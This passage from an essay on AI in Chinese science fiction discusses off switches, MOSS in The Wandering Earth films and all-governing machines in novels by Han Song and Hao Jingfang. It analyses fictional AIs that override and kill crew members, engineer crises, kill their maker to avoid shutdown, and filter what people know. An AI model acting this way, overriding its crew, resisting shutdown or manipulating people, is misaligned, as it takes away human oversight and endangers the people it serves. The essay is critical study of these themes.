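In *Split No. 9* (*Fenti 9 hao*, 2018), a doctor uses a robot as a treatment for a patient in a vegetative state. The robot keeps a psychological link with the patient while she lives among other people. Huang Mingfen describes how she gradually becomes self-aware and able to make major decisions of her own. When the patient wakes up, the robot feels that her task is complete and decides to turn herself off.

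This shutdown is the easiest in any of these stories, because no one has to notice a danger, hurry to a control room or overcome any resistance. It is also the one people control least. The doctor gets a good result because the robot happens to agree that she herself is no longer needed. If the robot had wanted to go on living, her self-awareness would have been a reason to hesitate before switching her off. Huang Mingfen takes the ending as a sign that the film-makers still put human beings first. The treatment has produced two conscious beings, and the robot's shutdown spares the human characters from deciding what to do with her.

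Liu's digital Mao has a similar attitude. In the conversation that ends *China 2185*, he tells the leader that immortality is just another form of death, and he seems at ease with his own end. It is a little convenient that the most feared of the six minds is the one that accepts dying.

In the animated film *Next Gen* (*Weilai jiqi cheng*), a battle robot kills the entrepreneur who manufactured it and wears his body as a disguise. Whether or not the robot intends it, this is an effective way to avoid being switched off, because people who suspect that a product is dangerous would naturally turn to its manufacturer, whom the robot is impersonating. The robot runs wild for a time but is destroyed at the end of the film. Huang Mingfen sees the same preference for human beings in this ending as in *Split No. 9*, although the robot in *Split No. 9* gives up its existence willingly rather than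 being defeated in a fight.

The holder of the switch may also refuse to use it. In the short film *Until the End of the World* (*Zhidao shijie de jintou*, 2021), the "system" that rules a future society orders an artificial human, Adam0215, to destroy a robot, Eva0106. He disobeys because he thinks she can be repaired. His reason is practical as well as kind, and it applies to many of the other stories, where characters in a hurry to stop a machine seldom ask whether they could fix it. Zhao, for example, wrote his double's program but doesn't seem to consider changing it.

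### Switches out of reach

The shutdowns eventually work. Zhao's double, the pulsars and the robot in *Next Gen* all lose. An astronaut also destroys MOSS, the space station's artificial intelligence in the 2019 film *The Wandering Earth*. The pulsars' defeat is the hardest to believe. They control every connected system in China and have six centuries of thinking time, yet the leader's switch still works when she reaches it.

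In Han Yan's film *Per Aspera Ad Astra*, which opened in Chinese cinemas on 17 February 2026, the off switch is hard to reach. According to Netflix's summary, a spaceship's AI malfunctions and endangers the passengers. To save them, a technician must enter a crew member's dream to get a key code. The way into the dream is a virtual system called "Good Dreams", which lets people create and control their own dream worlds. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Per Aspera Ad Astra (2026 film)*, the system's administrator and the ship's captain become trapped in a series of dreams, where they fight with cutlery in a restaurant and turn into assassins and ninjas.

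Giving the code to only one person is sensible in that it protects a ship from saboteurs and from crew members who panic. But the ship is in serious trouble if that person cannot be woken or has forgotten the code. The film adds a further risk by making the characters rely on one unsafe computer system to save them from another.

An off switch can also be far too easy to reach. In *Made 2 hao* (2013), a small boy called Xiaohu knows that overworked robots crash. His single mother works all day, and he is afraid that she will crash too, so he switches off the electricity for the whole area in the hope of rebooting her. The scene is touching, but Xiaohu, like the leader in *China 2185*, cuts everyone's power to stop one thing, and unlike her, he has the wrong target.

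Even a reliable switch within easy reach is useless if nobody sees a reason to press it. In the short film *Song of Life* (*Shengming zhi ge*, 2021), which shares its title with a story by Wang Jinkang, a robot named Yuanyuan plays a piece of music whose sequence matches a sequence of DNA. This shows that she has mastered the secret of life, and living things around her burst into flames. Huang Mingfen uses the film as an example of robots that develop at a different speed from people. Zhao had some warning, because any office worker would have recognised his double's misbehaviour. Yuanyuan's music gives no such warning, and once the fire starts, a switch is too late to prevent the harm.

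Some films turn to time travel when it is too late to control the robots in the present. In *Time-Space Rescue Team* (*Shikong jiuyuandui*, 2019), large numbers of biological robots mutate on 5 January 2050 because of an experiment in 2015, so the characters have to go back to solve the problem there. In *Hard Drive Girl* (*Yingpan shaonü*, 2016), Jin Gang has caused a social crisis by developing too many intelligent robots. He sends an assassin fifty years into the past to kill his younger self rather than trying to switch the robots off.

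## MOSS in the Wandering Earth films

In *The Wandering Earth* (2019), the astronaut Liu Peiqiang sets fire to MOSS, the computer that runs his space station, because he has no off switch for it. MOSS is the best-known artificial intelligence in Chinese film, and Chinese engineers have since named real systems after it. It pursues a goal that a world government secretly approved, to the point of leaving 3.5 billion people to die. It does this without breaking down or taking an order too literally, as Lili did with her husband's papers.

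Frant Gwo (Guo Fan) directed *The Wandering Earth* and its 2023 prequel, *The Wandering Earth 2*. Both are loosely based on a story Liu Cixin published in 2000. The first film earned 4.687 billion yuan (about $694 million) and the prequel 4.043 billion, according to *'Wandering Earth 3' script keeps being revised amid China's rapid tech progress* (Jiang, 2026). The first film earned about four and a half times as much as all seven Chinese science-fiction films released in 2025 combined.

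### The secret backup plan

The Sun is expanding and will swallow the Earth within a century. The United Earth Government therefore builds 10,000 giant engines to push the planet to another star 4.2 light years away. The journey will take 2,500 years. A space station called the Navigator travels 100,000 kilometres from the Earth to guide it, give warnings and relay messages.

The station has a second purpose, which Liu discovers only during a crisis. Moegirlpedia's *Template: The Wandering Earth (Film)*, a page in a Chinese fan encyclopedia, reproduces an official chronology from a book about the making of the film and from an exhibition. In it, a Brazilian scientist named Gilmar Dos Santos argues that nobody can move a planet and that people should escape in ships. His side loses the public debate but secretly keeps working on long-range spacecraft and artificial intelligence. In 2038 its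 program, MOSS Origin, passes the Turing test, in which a machine must convince people in conversation that it is human.

Three years later, Gilmar's group sends the United Nations a secret proposal called "Fire Seed". The UN would build a large station, supposedly for navigation, and stock it with everything people need to start again elsewhere. Gilmar recommends making an artificial intelligence the station's real controller so that the plan goes ahead. The UN approves Fire Seed in 2043 but tells the public only about a navigation station.

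Gilmar presumably wanted a machine in charge because a human crew with families on Earth might refuse to leave them. Liu, who has a son there, does refuse. So MOSS's designers deliberately gave it the power to overrule the crew in case they objected.

### A correct forecast and a missing option

When the Earth passes Jupiter to pick up speed, a surge in Jupiter's gravity stops 4,771 engines and leaves the Earth 37 hours from a collision. While rescue teams set out to restart the engines, MOSS puts the station's crew into hibernation, on the grounds that this frees resources for the rescue.

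MOSS later announces that it had calculated the outcome 0.42 seconds after the emergency plan began. In the transcript on Moegirlpedia, it adds that the government knew this and organised the rescue anyway. One and a half million rescuers get 71 per cent of the propulsion engines and all the steering engines running, but Jupiter's pull is now stronger than their combined thrust. MOSS declares the journey a failure and broadcasts a farewell telling people to go home and hug their parents. It prepares to leave with 300,000 frozen human embryos, 100 million crop seeds, genetic records of the known plants and animals, and a digital archive of civilisation.

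The engines restart and the Earth keeps falling, as MOSS forecast, but MOSS has left out an option. Liu's son, Liu Qi, realises that Jupiter is pulling away the Earth's air and that the mixture of oxygen and hydrogen between the planets would burn. If the jet from an engine could reach the mixture, the explosion would push the Earth clear. MOSS doubts that this will work, and at first the jet falls short.

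By then Liu Peiqiang has broken out of hibernation. MOSS wakes his Russian colleague Makarov to stop him, but Makarov joins him instead, and the station's automatic defences kill Makarov during a spacewalk. In the control room, MOSS cancels every attempt by Liu to override the evacuation, but Liu persuades the government to open its communication channels so that his son's team can call other rescuers to help. According to TV Tropes, he then turns off the fire-extinguishing system and burns the computer with a bottle of vodka from Makarov. He flies the station, which MOSS was saving for the next planet, into the jet, igniting the gases and giving the Earth the push it needs to survive.

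MOSS and Liu count different things, so their disagreement doesn't simply show that human instinct is better than MOSS's arithmetic. If only the survival of civilisation matters, Liu should gamble the station only if his chance of saving the Earth is better than the station's chance of founding a colony by itself. If the number of people matters, he should accept much worse odds, because the Earth holds 3.5 billion people and the station holds 300,000 embryos. Even if every embryo counts as a person and the station is certain to arrive, the gamble is worth taking at any chance above about one in 12,000. Someone who fears extinction more than any other outcome could still side with MOSS, because a failed gamble would leave no survivors.

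### 550W and the ban on digital life

When the prequel begins in 2044, the government has already decided to move the planet to escape the Sun. It has shut down and banned the rival project, digital life, which would copy human minds into computers. Supporters of digital life destroy the space elevator at Libreville in Gabon, along with a government base and a space station.

The plan to move the planet relies more and more on the 550 series of quantum computers. A newsreader in the film reports that these machines have replaced many industrial workers and have helped to build 5,321 engines in fourteen years, making their own decisions. The latest model, 550W, is meant to run the Navigator. "550W" reads "MOSS" when turned upside down. This origin is hard to reconcile with the older chronology, in which MOSS is finished by 2044 and comes from Gilmar's secret group.

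In one scene, 550W interviews Liu Peiqiang, who wants a post on the station to secure places for his family in an underground city. According to an amateur review, Peliplat's *Rating C+|The Wandering Earth II*, the computer asks him for the best solution to his family's problem. Liu would sacrifice his father-in-law so that his wife could look after their son underground. 550W answers that his wife, who is ill, should die and that the grandfather should go with the boy. Liu loses his temper, and the exchange turns out to be part of a stress test designed for him. In the chronology, Liu's wife dies in 2059 and the grandfather takes the boy underground that year, as 550W recommended.

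The other main character is Tu Hengyu, a computer scientist who lost his wife and his daughter Yaya in a traffic accident, according to Windows on Worlds' *The Wandering Earth II (流浪地球2, Frant Gwo, 2023)*. He keeps a two-minute sample of Yaya's mind on an older machine, 550A, and wants to give her a complete life. In 2058 he breaks into 550W's room, locks himself in and uploads her. He has calculated that 550W needs only 87 seconds to develop the sample into a full digital person, and it succeeds. But the engines on the Moon explode, and the Moon starts falling towards the Earth.

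The police arrest Tu. The government decides to blow up the Moon with the world's nuclear weapons and fire the Earth's engines to escape the debris. To fire the engines together, it has to restart the internet, which has also been banned, from servers in Beijing, Tokyo and Dulles in the United States. Tu's mentor, Ma Zhao, gets him released to help in Beijing and offers him a copy of Yaya to secure his cooperation. The building floods and Ma drowns. Before Tu drowns too, he uploads a recording of his own mind. His digital copy finds Yaya inside the network, and together they restart the server just in time.

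### What MOSS admits

During the closing credits, the computer, which now calls itself MOSS, speaks to the digital Tu. It reveals that it was behind all the major crises, including some that have not happened yet.

Viewers have described MOSS's motive in at least three ways. Windows on Worlds describes MOSS as saving humanity by destroying mankind. Others think it is testing people, partly because the characters receive mysterious messages from the future before the crises. Others believe it has judged humanity a threat.

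The dialogue favours the idea that MOSS wants to save humanity, though it would destroy people to continue their civilisation. In Peliplat's partial English version, MOSS says it acted to overcome people's "obsession with history, the present, and the future", then adds, "The best way to continue human civilization is to destroy you." These lines don't mention a test or any danger to MOSS, so people are a threat only in the sense that they endanger their own civilisation. MOSS had the same goal in the 2019 film, when it was ready to let the Earth fall into Jupiter and leave with the embryos.

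It is unclear what "destroy" means. Peliplat suggests that MOSS has found digital life more likely to succeed than moving the planet, and so wants to end biological life. The scene supports this reading, since MOSS is talking to a drowned man whose mind it now holds. But in the quoted lines, MOSS doesn't promise to copy anyone else.

If MOSS wants to destroy humanity, it is also odd that people survive crisis after crisis, since it has influence over most of the world's engines. Their survival would make more sense if the crises were tests, or attempts to frighten people into uploading their minds. MOSS may also be exaggerating, since the main evidence that it planned everything is its own claim.

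### How much is Tu's fault?

Windows on Worlds gives Tu much of the blame, because he puts Yaya before the Earth and so creates the system that becomes MOSS. The case against him is fairly strong, since he knows about the ban, locks the door so that nobody can stop him, and makes everyone else bear the risk of an experiment that benefits only him and his daughter.

The scene in the credits weakens the idea that Tu caused the disaster by himself. If MOSS brought the Moon down on purpose, Tu only gave it an opportunity. MOSS also takes responsibility for the crisis of 2044, fourteen years before Tu uploads Yaya to 550W. Perhaps an earlier computer was already plotting. Peliplat blames the whole 550 series, and Tu's sample of Yaya was on one of those machines at the time. Or perhaps MOSS can act on the past, as the messages from the future hint, in which case it may be impossible to say where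 the trouble began.

The government is also partly to blame. It arrests the man who broke the ban but keeps the computer he used, which later runs the Navigator. When Ma needs Tu's skills, he is willing to use a banned copy of a dead child to persuade him to help.

Tu commits nearly the same offence twice. His first upload almost destroys the Earth, and his second helps to save it. It seems fairer to judge him by what he could have foreseen than purely by these results. He gambled with other people's safety for a private reason the first time, but by the second, the engines were about to fail anyway and he was about to drown.

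### Calculation and human choice

MOSS can seem consequentialist, judging actions only by their results. A Peliplat reviewer argues that people and machines disagree about what "optimal" means because people include their feelings in the calculation and the computer does not. The reviewer thinks neither side is superior. The interview with Liu fits this view quite well, but it doesn't make him an opponent of calculation. He is as ready as 550W to give up a relative and disagrees only about which one.

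People in the prequel make similar trades on a larger scale. When cracking the nuclear weapons' codes would take another 714 hours, 300 older astronauts volunteer to set the weapons off by hand and die on the Moon. A consequentialist would approve of their decision. Unlike 550W, which offered the life of Liu's wife, the astronauts offer their own lives.

Achouche's *Review of The Wandering Earth II* emphasises cooperation and unity, which the film contrasts with the doubts of Western governments. The Chinese delegate urges the world to put unity first, and China finishes the prototype engines alone when every other country gives up. Achouche connects this with China's efforts to improve its image abroad. On this view, people survive because they choose to act together when the odds are bad. Even MOSS seems to agree when Liu asks whether mankind will survive, replying that human choices have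 always decided the fate of civilisations.

The first film supports this fairly well, since rescuers come to help with a plan that MOSS doubts. The prequel supports it less clearly. The astronauts' sacrifice destroys the Moon, but the Earth escapes the debris only because two digital people, whose existence the government has forbidden, restart a server. Fire Seed was also a collective human decision, though only a few people knew about it.

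A Marxist reading of the prequel casts much more doubt on this unity. It starts with the workers, who almost vanish from the story once the 550 series can build engines by itself. Any conflict between workers and those who profit from their work disappears with them, leaving only dangers from outside, such as the Sun and the falling Moon. On this reading, MOSS has learned that people will cooperate only against an external threat and would otherwise destroy each other, so it keeps manufacturing threats, which may even include the expanding Sun.

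The evidence for this includes captions that announce disasters before they happen. One announces a "solar helium flash" 34 years after 2044, a date that only MOSS could know within the story. Early in the film, Liu also asks his trainer whether the solar crisis is real. The trainer replies that it must be, or there would be no point in all the fighting.

This reading explains why people keep surviving MOSS's crises. It fits less well with what MOSS says, because a machine that needs humanity united and working has no reason to destroy it. In the 2019 film, when people from many countries do unite to save the Earth, MOSS tries to leave. The weakest part of the reading is the claim that MOSS faked the danger from the Sun. In the official chronology, a Chinese astronomer warns in 1977 that the Sun's core is speeding up, six decades before MOSS Origin passes its test, and telescopes confirm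 it in 2026. MOSS could have invented the danger only if it could affect the past. The captions may also have no hidden meaning.

### The debt to HAL 9000

A 2023 RogerEbert.com review of *The Wandering Earth II* calls MOSS "HAL 9000-esque". HAL is the spaceship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a film Gwo has said he admires. Both computers have a red eye, and both know of a mission purpose that the astronauts on duty do not. Each turns against its crew, an astronaut dies outside the ship, and a survivor gets inside and disables the computer.

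HAL and MOSS differ in where the blame lies. HAL reports a fault in equipment that works, so its crew has good reason to think the computer is faulty. MOSS's forecast about the engines is correct, and its plan has official approval. Repairing HAL might have prevented the deaths in *2001*, but MOSS would leave the Earth behind even when working perfectly. Gwo borrowed much of Kubrick's staging for a story about a bad instruction.

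The science-fiction writer Fei Dao asks which values people should have taught MOSS. An obvious answer is to care about living people as well as civilisation, which would have given it a reason to keep looking for another option after the first 0.42 seconds. But caring about people does not settle much by itself. Tu cares about Yaya so much that he endangers everyone else, and Liu's concern for his family has already led him to offer up his father-in-law. A rule never to abandon the Earth would also have been risky, because if Liu Qi's idea had failed, there would have been no embryos left either.

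MOSS might have done better if it had valued leaving the decision to others. The government had known the forecast for a day and a half, but the rescuers, whose lives were at stake, apparently had not. They might have chosen to keep trying and also wanted the station to leave as insurance, in which case MOSS would not have had to fight Liu.

### Is a digital copy a survivor?

The case for digital life is stronger than the prequel makes it look by giving it terrorists for supporters. A digital person needs no food, air or place in an underground city. Moving the planet means stopping its rotation, and in the closing narration of the first film, the floods that follow kill nearly half the world's population. People get places in the underground cities by lottery, and the journey will last a hundred generations.

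Tu's argument is more personal. Windows on Worlds reports that when Ma doubts that the digital Yaya is real, Tu tells him he has no right to define what "real" means. The American delegate in the film says that 91 per cent of Americans don't believe in moving the planet and that the Senate may restart the digital project. These invented details make digital life a serious rival within the story.

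The most familiar objection is that copying a person doesn't save them. Tu's copy goes on to meet Yaya, but the man in the flooded building still drowns. The computers would also have to survive the expanding Sun, so someone would still need to move or protect them. Whoever runs the machine also controls the digital people in it. By the end of the prequel, MOSS has several copies of Tu, though he never asked for more than one. The pulsars in *China 2185* have a similar weakness because they all depend on a network that someone else can shut down.

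Real viewers have not settled the matter either. Peliplat calls the film's discussion of digital life fresh but does not take a side. In *What can a science fiction blockbuster teach us about China's worldview* (2024), a political theorist at the London School of Economics describes a panel at the British Film Institute that included the novelist Chen Qiufan, and asks whether digital life is the answer to extinction. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Wandering Earth II* treats digital immortality as one of the questions that make the story thought-provoking. On Douban, a Chinese review site, the prequel averages 8.3 out of 10 from about 1.2 million ratings, but a viewer who gave it full marks could be on either side of the argument about Yaya.

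### The third film

Gwo is still working on MOSS. In August 2026 he said he had been revising the script of *The Wandering Earth 3* for two and a half years because China's technology was advancing too quickly. He described the feeling as a "desperate pride", according to Jiang. Jiang's examples are reusable rockets, nuclear fusion and asteroid defence, so the remark is not specifically about artificial intelligence.

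In June 2026, China Film Report's *The Wandering Earth 3 Follows AI Developments Throughout* quoted the film's script adviser, Wang Hongwei, as saying that the crew was following AI developments closely. Wang said this affected the writing, the production methods and the ideas about the future of AI that the film-makers want to convey. He did not say what those ideas are or whether they have changed MOSS.

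*The Wandering Earth 3* will come out in two parts. Part one opens on 6 February 2027, and part two should follow in 2028. China Film Report's *Shen Teng and Michelle Yeoh Join The Wandering Earth 3* (2026) reports that the producers scheduled part one for the Lunar New Year season at a national film showcase in October 2026. Shen, Yeoh and Christoph Waltz will join the returning cast. One likely subject is the solar helium flash from the prequel's captions, which would strike in 2078, three years after Liu Peiqiang burned MOSS.

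## Machines that govern people

MOSS runs a single space station. In several Chinese novels and stories, people hand over the news, the weather, the hospitals and eventually most of the thinking to a machine, usually because it is good at the job. It then becomes hard to tell who controls whom, because anyone who wants to correct the machine has to rely on the information it provides.

In these stories, a machine that governs people may oppress them, or they may forget how to manage without it, however kindly it treats them. It may also stop working, which would be a disaster for everyone who depends on it. The remedies conflict, because a machine with many backups is less likely to fail but harder to get rid of if it becomes a tyrant.

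People can come to depend on an AI without ever deciding to, because no single step looks like a transfer of power. In Urbanomic's *Zhurong on Mars*, an AI named Zhurong always meets its quotas early, so people gradually give it more to do. It manages a city's traffic and climate, picks the music and scents for public places, clears ships to dock and waters the gardens. With each job it gets more data and computing power, improves its algorithms and earns further responsibilities.

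A machine can also manage a city without ruling it. In the web novel *Wasteland* (*Feitu*, 2010), a computer system joined to the brain of a gang boss called Leon manages Hidden Moon City, the hero's base. It still has some of Leon's memories. Bao and Chen class it as an assistant because it works for the hero. Leon is arguably the one oppressed in this arrangement.

### Amando, the heart of the world

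Han Song's novel *2066: Red Star over America* gives the fullest picture of a society that depends on a machine. Han, who was born in 1965, is a journalist at the state news agency Xinhua. He wrote the novel in 1998 and 1999 and published it in 2000. Its current title plays on *Red Star over China*, Edgar Snow's 1937 book about the Chinese Communists. In the novel, China dominates the world by 2066, and the United States is bankrupt and close to civil war.

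Guder summarises the novel chapter by chapter in *Chinesische Dystopien auf amerikanischem Boden*. The narrator, Tang Long, is a sixteen-year-old prodigy at the board game Go who flies to America with the Chinese national team. He has grown up with Amando, a computer system that creates the virtual world in which Chinese people spend most of their lives. Amando also directs and monitors everyone in the civilised world through a processor at the back of each person's head. It has done most of humanity's thinking for some time, and people call it the "heart of the world".

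*Social criticism in Han Song's science fiction* (Tempelaar, 2018) explains that Amando studied Tang's DNA and decided that his only purpose in life was to play Go. Tang came from a test tube, and the government assigned him his parents. His China has no crime or divorce, and people apply for euthanasia at 120 so as not to burden society.

Later in the novel, Tang describes his country to some teenagers in America. He says an Office for Climate and State of Mind makes every season feel like spring, and free-thinking musicians and poets live everywhere. Occasional hailstorms wipe these artists out, which keeps the public mood under control. His listeners are delighted with the place. Tang cannot bring himself to admit that he often wanted to escape the emptiness of life in Amando's network.

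Apart from the hail, hardly anyone would notice this oppression. Amando doesn't need to frighten Tang into playing Go, because Tang has never known what else to do with himself.

### When Amando leaves

During the tournament, terrorists blow up the dykes that protect New York, and the team loses its connection to Amando. Stranded in the World Trade Center, Tang realises how helpless they are without Amando. They finally reach it through an ancient IBM computer. Tang then loses his access port in the flood and feels that life without Amando is pointless.

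A gang of armed young Asian Americans pulls Tang out of the water. Their leader, Suzuki, is the only person on their ship who can still connect to Amando, and he holds "press conferences" to pass on the news he has selected. Tang can't understand why the others simply believe him. A Korean boy named Lee says that too much news pollutes the brain. Lee doesn't mind if Suzuki lies, because he would never find out. Tang reluctantly recognises that he had treated Amando's news in much the same way at home. Suzuki also announces that China has collapsed, which turns out to be false.

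This is the novel's most convincing account of dependence, partly because it doesn't require a superhuman machine. Suzuki is an ordinary bully who has the only working connection. His followers could question him, but they have lost the habit and have no other source to check him against.

Experts have long warned that Amando has somehow become conscious and may not be friendly. When it starts to fail, a crisis team in Beijing cannot tell whether hackers have attacked it or it is causing the faults itself. The head of China's national information committee later concludes that it broke down because of an unconscious dislike of humanity, and he respects it for that. An old man Tang meets during the war also says Amando destroyed itself.

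This machine is surprisingly restrained for a hostile one. It has direct access to an enormous number of minds, yet the worst thing it does to people is leave them. Its departure still distresses those who have let it think for them. Suzuki's gang feel an inner shivering when it goes and weep with fear, and some of them decide that it has moved to a higher dimension rather than died.

The collapse also makes the American civil war bloodier. Neither side can fight in cyberspace any more, so both turn to conventional weapons, which they can barely control because their communications are in chaos. Far more civilians die than soldiers. Chinese officials, who have experience only of virtual warfare, have to restart a twentieth-century telegraph network. Amando's absence explains only part of the disaster, since America was falling apart long before and the dykes were blown up for other reasons.

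In this novel, people who never had Amando cope better, and the skills needed to live without it survive mainly among those who were too poor to be connected. Susan, a member of the gang with family roots in Shanghai, grew up in the real world because her family could not afford a connection. She can draw maps, and she gives Tang one, along with a compass, when he sets off across the country alone. A minority of Americans also seem liberated by the collapse and start to have new ideas.

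Tang adapts too, though not in a way his parents would have chosen. He loses his gift for Go and becomes a talented killer. Tempelaar takes this as a criticism of total control, which had suppressed Tang's violent nature without giving him a character of his own. That may be right, but by then Tang has survived a flood, torture and several battles, and a boy from a much freer country might have changed in the same way.

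Near the end, human rule appears to return. A Chinese colonel tells Tang that 100,000 Chinese soldiers have come to save America, that Amando is beyond repair and that everything at home is excellent. Tang telephones his parents on an old-fashioned landline. Tempelaar finds this recovery puzzling because a whole nation suddenly had to move from a virtual world to the real one, and Han says almost nothing about how it managed. Perhaps the government kept enough of its old machinery to take over, or Han may have neglected the point, as he does several other plot strands.

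Back in Shanghai, Tang has a vision in which America was never destroyed and he never went anywhere. Tempelaar suggests this could mean Tang never left Amando's virtual world, in which case Amando did not collapse and still governs him. Tang could not check this by looking around, because everything he saw would come from Amando.

### Everyone is a patient

Han returned to an all-powerful AI in a trilogy of novels, *Hospital*, *Exorcism* and *Dead Souls*. The hero, Yang Wei, is a forty-year-old government employee who writes songs in his spare time. On a business trip he collapses with stomach pain and wakes three days later as two hotel employees are taking him to hospital. *Qishu* (2024), a Paris Review essay by the trilogy's English translator, Michael Berry, describes how Yang Wei then goes through countless tests and operations, waits in long queues and tries to catch the attention of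 mysterious doctors, but nobody will give him a diagnosis.

The hospital turns out to be the entire world, and everyone is a patient in an endless cycle of suffering. In UCLA International Institute's *Making contemporary Chinese fiction accessible to Americans* (2025), Berry explains that an algorithm called Siming, the "Director of Destinies", is in control.

Tang trusts Amando because his life is comfortable, whereas Yang Wei cannot leave the hospital because he is in pain and does not know why. Without a diagnosis, he can't judge whether a treatment is working or whether he ever needed it. He also can't compare himself with healthy people, as a patient usually could, because there are none. When *Exorcism* won a Chinese science-fiction prize in 2017, the jury remarked that artificial intelligence "can make everybody a patient". A medical system that did this could gain unlimited power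 without forbidding anything.

Siming eventually goes out of control, throws the hospital into greater chaos and tries to kill itself. Han's two great machines, Amando and Siming, share the unusual fault of wanting to destroy themselves, while everyone who depends on them has a reason to keep them running. In *China 2185*, by contrast, the leader has to fight her way to an off switch.

Yang Wei remains a patient even after he dies. In the last volume, he drowns after a hospital ship sinks and then comes back to life, according to the Publishers Weekly review *Dead Souls*. The characters cannot agree on whether the year is 1976, 2049 or 2066. Books like these are a poor place to look for a precise theory of machine government. Berry thinks readers should experience the trilogy more than analyse it, and he has sometimes wondered whether an AI program gone haywire wrote it.

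### Zeus and the island

Hao Jingfang's machines are much calmer. Hao, who won a Hugo Award in 2016 for "Folding Beijing", also works at the China Development Research Foundation, where a project on AI and employment began in 2017. That year she published *The Other Shore of Humanity* (*Ren zhi bi'an*), a collection of six stories and two essays about AI. Xiuqi Huang (2024) notes in *Nonhuman Sentience and the SF Other* that Hao ordered the stories roughly by how advanced the AI is, from everyday apps to superintelligence.

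In an early story, "Where Are You", a man's company sells a program that imitates its owners and talks for them when they are busy. When he quarrels with his girlfriend, his own copy comforts her before he can speak. She finds this insincere, and the product fails to win customers. "Humanity's Island" is set further in the future, when people have accepted a far more intrusive service. A global network called Zeus governs them through brain chips that make them cleverer but suppress their emotions. Society is orderly and civilised, and everyone obeys Zeus.

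Kai Ke, a spaceship captain, comes home to this world after more than a century in frozen sleep and is appalled. He believes that emotion, free will and autonomy make people human, and that Zeus has removed them. Zeus replies that free will never existed. It argues that any randomness in a physical universe would not amount to freedom, and that what people call a free choice is only one of several possible outcomes, often the most probable one.

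Kai Ke doesn't really refute this old argument. According to Huang, Kai Ke believes in humanity as others believe in a god. But he could have accepted Zeus's claims about physics and still objected. Many philosophers think that people act freely when they act on their own reasons and feelings, even if those have causes. On that view, it matters a great deal whether a decision comes from a person's own character or from a chip. By Zeus's argument, its own decisions are also no freer than anyone else's, so it doesn't follow that Zeus should be the one to decide.

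Zeus wants a "balanced, efficient, and fully controllable" world, and its subjects seem content with that. Their contentment doesn't justify Zeus's rule either, because Zeus helped produce it. The chips weaken the anger and longing that might have made people object.

The people under Zeus have lost the wish to manage but not, in any simple sense, the ability, since they are also more intelligent than before. Something similar happens in the web novel *Deep Space: The Wandering Fleet* (2019), where an enhancement programme gives people the reasoning powers of a robot. Bao and Chen describe how these people grow colder and colder and stop enjoying anything about being human.

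Kai Ke leaves Zeus in power and takes some of humanity to an island beyond its reach, the only place where humans rule again and can develop in their own way. This is a sensible compromise, because people who like Zeus can keep it and the rest of the world still has a working system. But it depends on Zeus leaving the islanders alone, and Zeus has said that it wants the world under full control.

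### Father, Prototype and the fences

In "Looking for Humanity" (*Xunzhao renlei*, 2002), by a web author writing as RAYSTORM, people also live inside a boundary, but here the machines draw it. Two powerful and very rational machines, Father and Prototype, preserve the genes of humans and of another species. They also build physical and non-physical fences around humans and other carbon-based beings, to "confine/protect" them, as Bao and Chen put it. Inside the fences, the machines set up a social order modelled on the human one.

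The arrangement ends in war. Bao and Chen blame the carbon-based side, whose suspicion of its guardians led to the fighting, and point out that the machines fought only to protect themselves. They conclude that the author views robots positively.

Yet the same article describes Father and Prototype as trying to bring whole civilisations under their discipline, which gives people good reason to be suspicious of them even if the machines fight only when attacked. The machines do have a case for this control if the species in their care are in danger of dying out. But they presumably could have told people why the restrictions existed and when they would end, which might have avoided the war. In another web novel, *The First Order*, the AI Zero gains complete control of human society and then gives it up.

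### The state, the market or the algorithm?

Many critics read these machines as portraits of the Chinese state, and the evidence is strongest for the Hospital trilogy. In his Paris Review essay, Berry points to the slogan "tell the good hospital story", which echoes Xi Jinping's instruction to "tell the good China story". He also links the hospital's "reform" to Deng Xiaoping's reforms and its violent uprisings to the Cultural Revolution. He thinks the hospital can stand for the Communist Party or for China itself. These echoes are hard to dismiss, but they concern the hospital more than the algorithm that runs it. According to a review published by Ohio State University, the English *Hospital* also differs slightly from the Chinese version because Berry combined several of Han's drafts.

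Tempelaar reads *2066* as a satire on the Chinese government's wish for complete control, in which America stands for *luan* (chaos), China stands for *zhi* (order), and Han takes both to extremes. Guder also finds subtle criticism of monopolies on power, alongside nationalist undertones. The nationalism is at least partly sincere. Han contributed to a bestselling 1996 book of essays that attacked American media for demonising China, and Tempelaar traces much of the novel's portrayal of a collapsing America to those essays.

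Liu Cixin rejects the political reading. In a 2012 newspaper article that Guder cites, he wrote that *2066* is neither a metaphor for reality nor a criticism of it, and that readers can only wander through it as Tang does. This is hard to accept because the first edition's subtitle presented the book as parables of the present and prophecies of the future, a pun on two Chinese words that are both pronounced *yuyan*. Han has given less guidance, saying that he writes to educate but cannot supply the background for readers who find him obscure.

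Foreign readers may prefer to see Han as a dissident. *Cultural Exchange* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2012) presented *2066* under a headline about the "subversive politics" of Chinese science fiction. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction warns against a "romance of dissidence", in which critics abroad value a Chinese work mainly because it angered the authorities. Han only partly fits that description. Much of his fiction is unavailable in China, but he is a prominent state-employed journalist, and mainland publishers have issued *2066* twice.

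It is also unclear whether Amando is the government's tool or its master. Tempelaar writes that the government controls people through it. But the officials in Beijing cannot diagnose or repair it, and it was Amando that gave the Go team its mission to save America. If the novel is about the state, it is partly about the state giving away its own power.

Tempelaar also compares Amando with China's social credit system, which the government outlined in 2014, and with the algorithms that choose people's news. Han finished the novel about fifteen years before that outline, so he cannot have been commenting on the system. The comparison with news feeds works better because it does not depend on what Han knew. Lee would rather not hear anything that Suzuki leaves out, so he would be comfortable with a feed that shows him only what he already believes.

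Hao wrote "Humanity's Island" to explore the conflict between perfection and freedom. In one of the essays in the collection, she worries that people will come to believe that data can represent everything about a person, which would lead to "humans resembling artificial intelligence". And she fears that people will no longer recognise any meaning in life more important than optimising profits. The market also matters in "Folding Beijing", her story about the unemployment that machine labour causes. Zeus sells nothing, but it treats people as numbers to improve, as both companies and governments do, so Hao's criticism does not need to single out either.

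Berry chose to translate the Hospital trilogy partly because he wanted a text that no AI translation platform could handle, and he spent five years on it. When *Dead Souls* came out in English, an AI bot wrote the first review.

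## Loyal machines and commanding Systems in web novels

Han Song could let Amando collapse partway through *2066* because he had only one book to fill, but web novelists have to write far more. The longest-running title on Qidian, one of China's main fiction platforms, has more than 41 million Chinese characters, according to The China Project. A hero in a story that long needs dependable help and a steady supply of things to do, and a machine can provide either. In many web novels a robot serves the hero, while in System novels an unseen program called the System gives him tasks, rewards and penalties.

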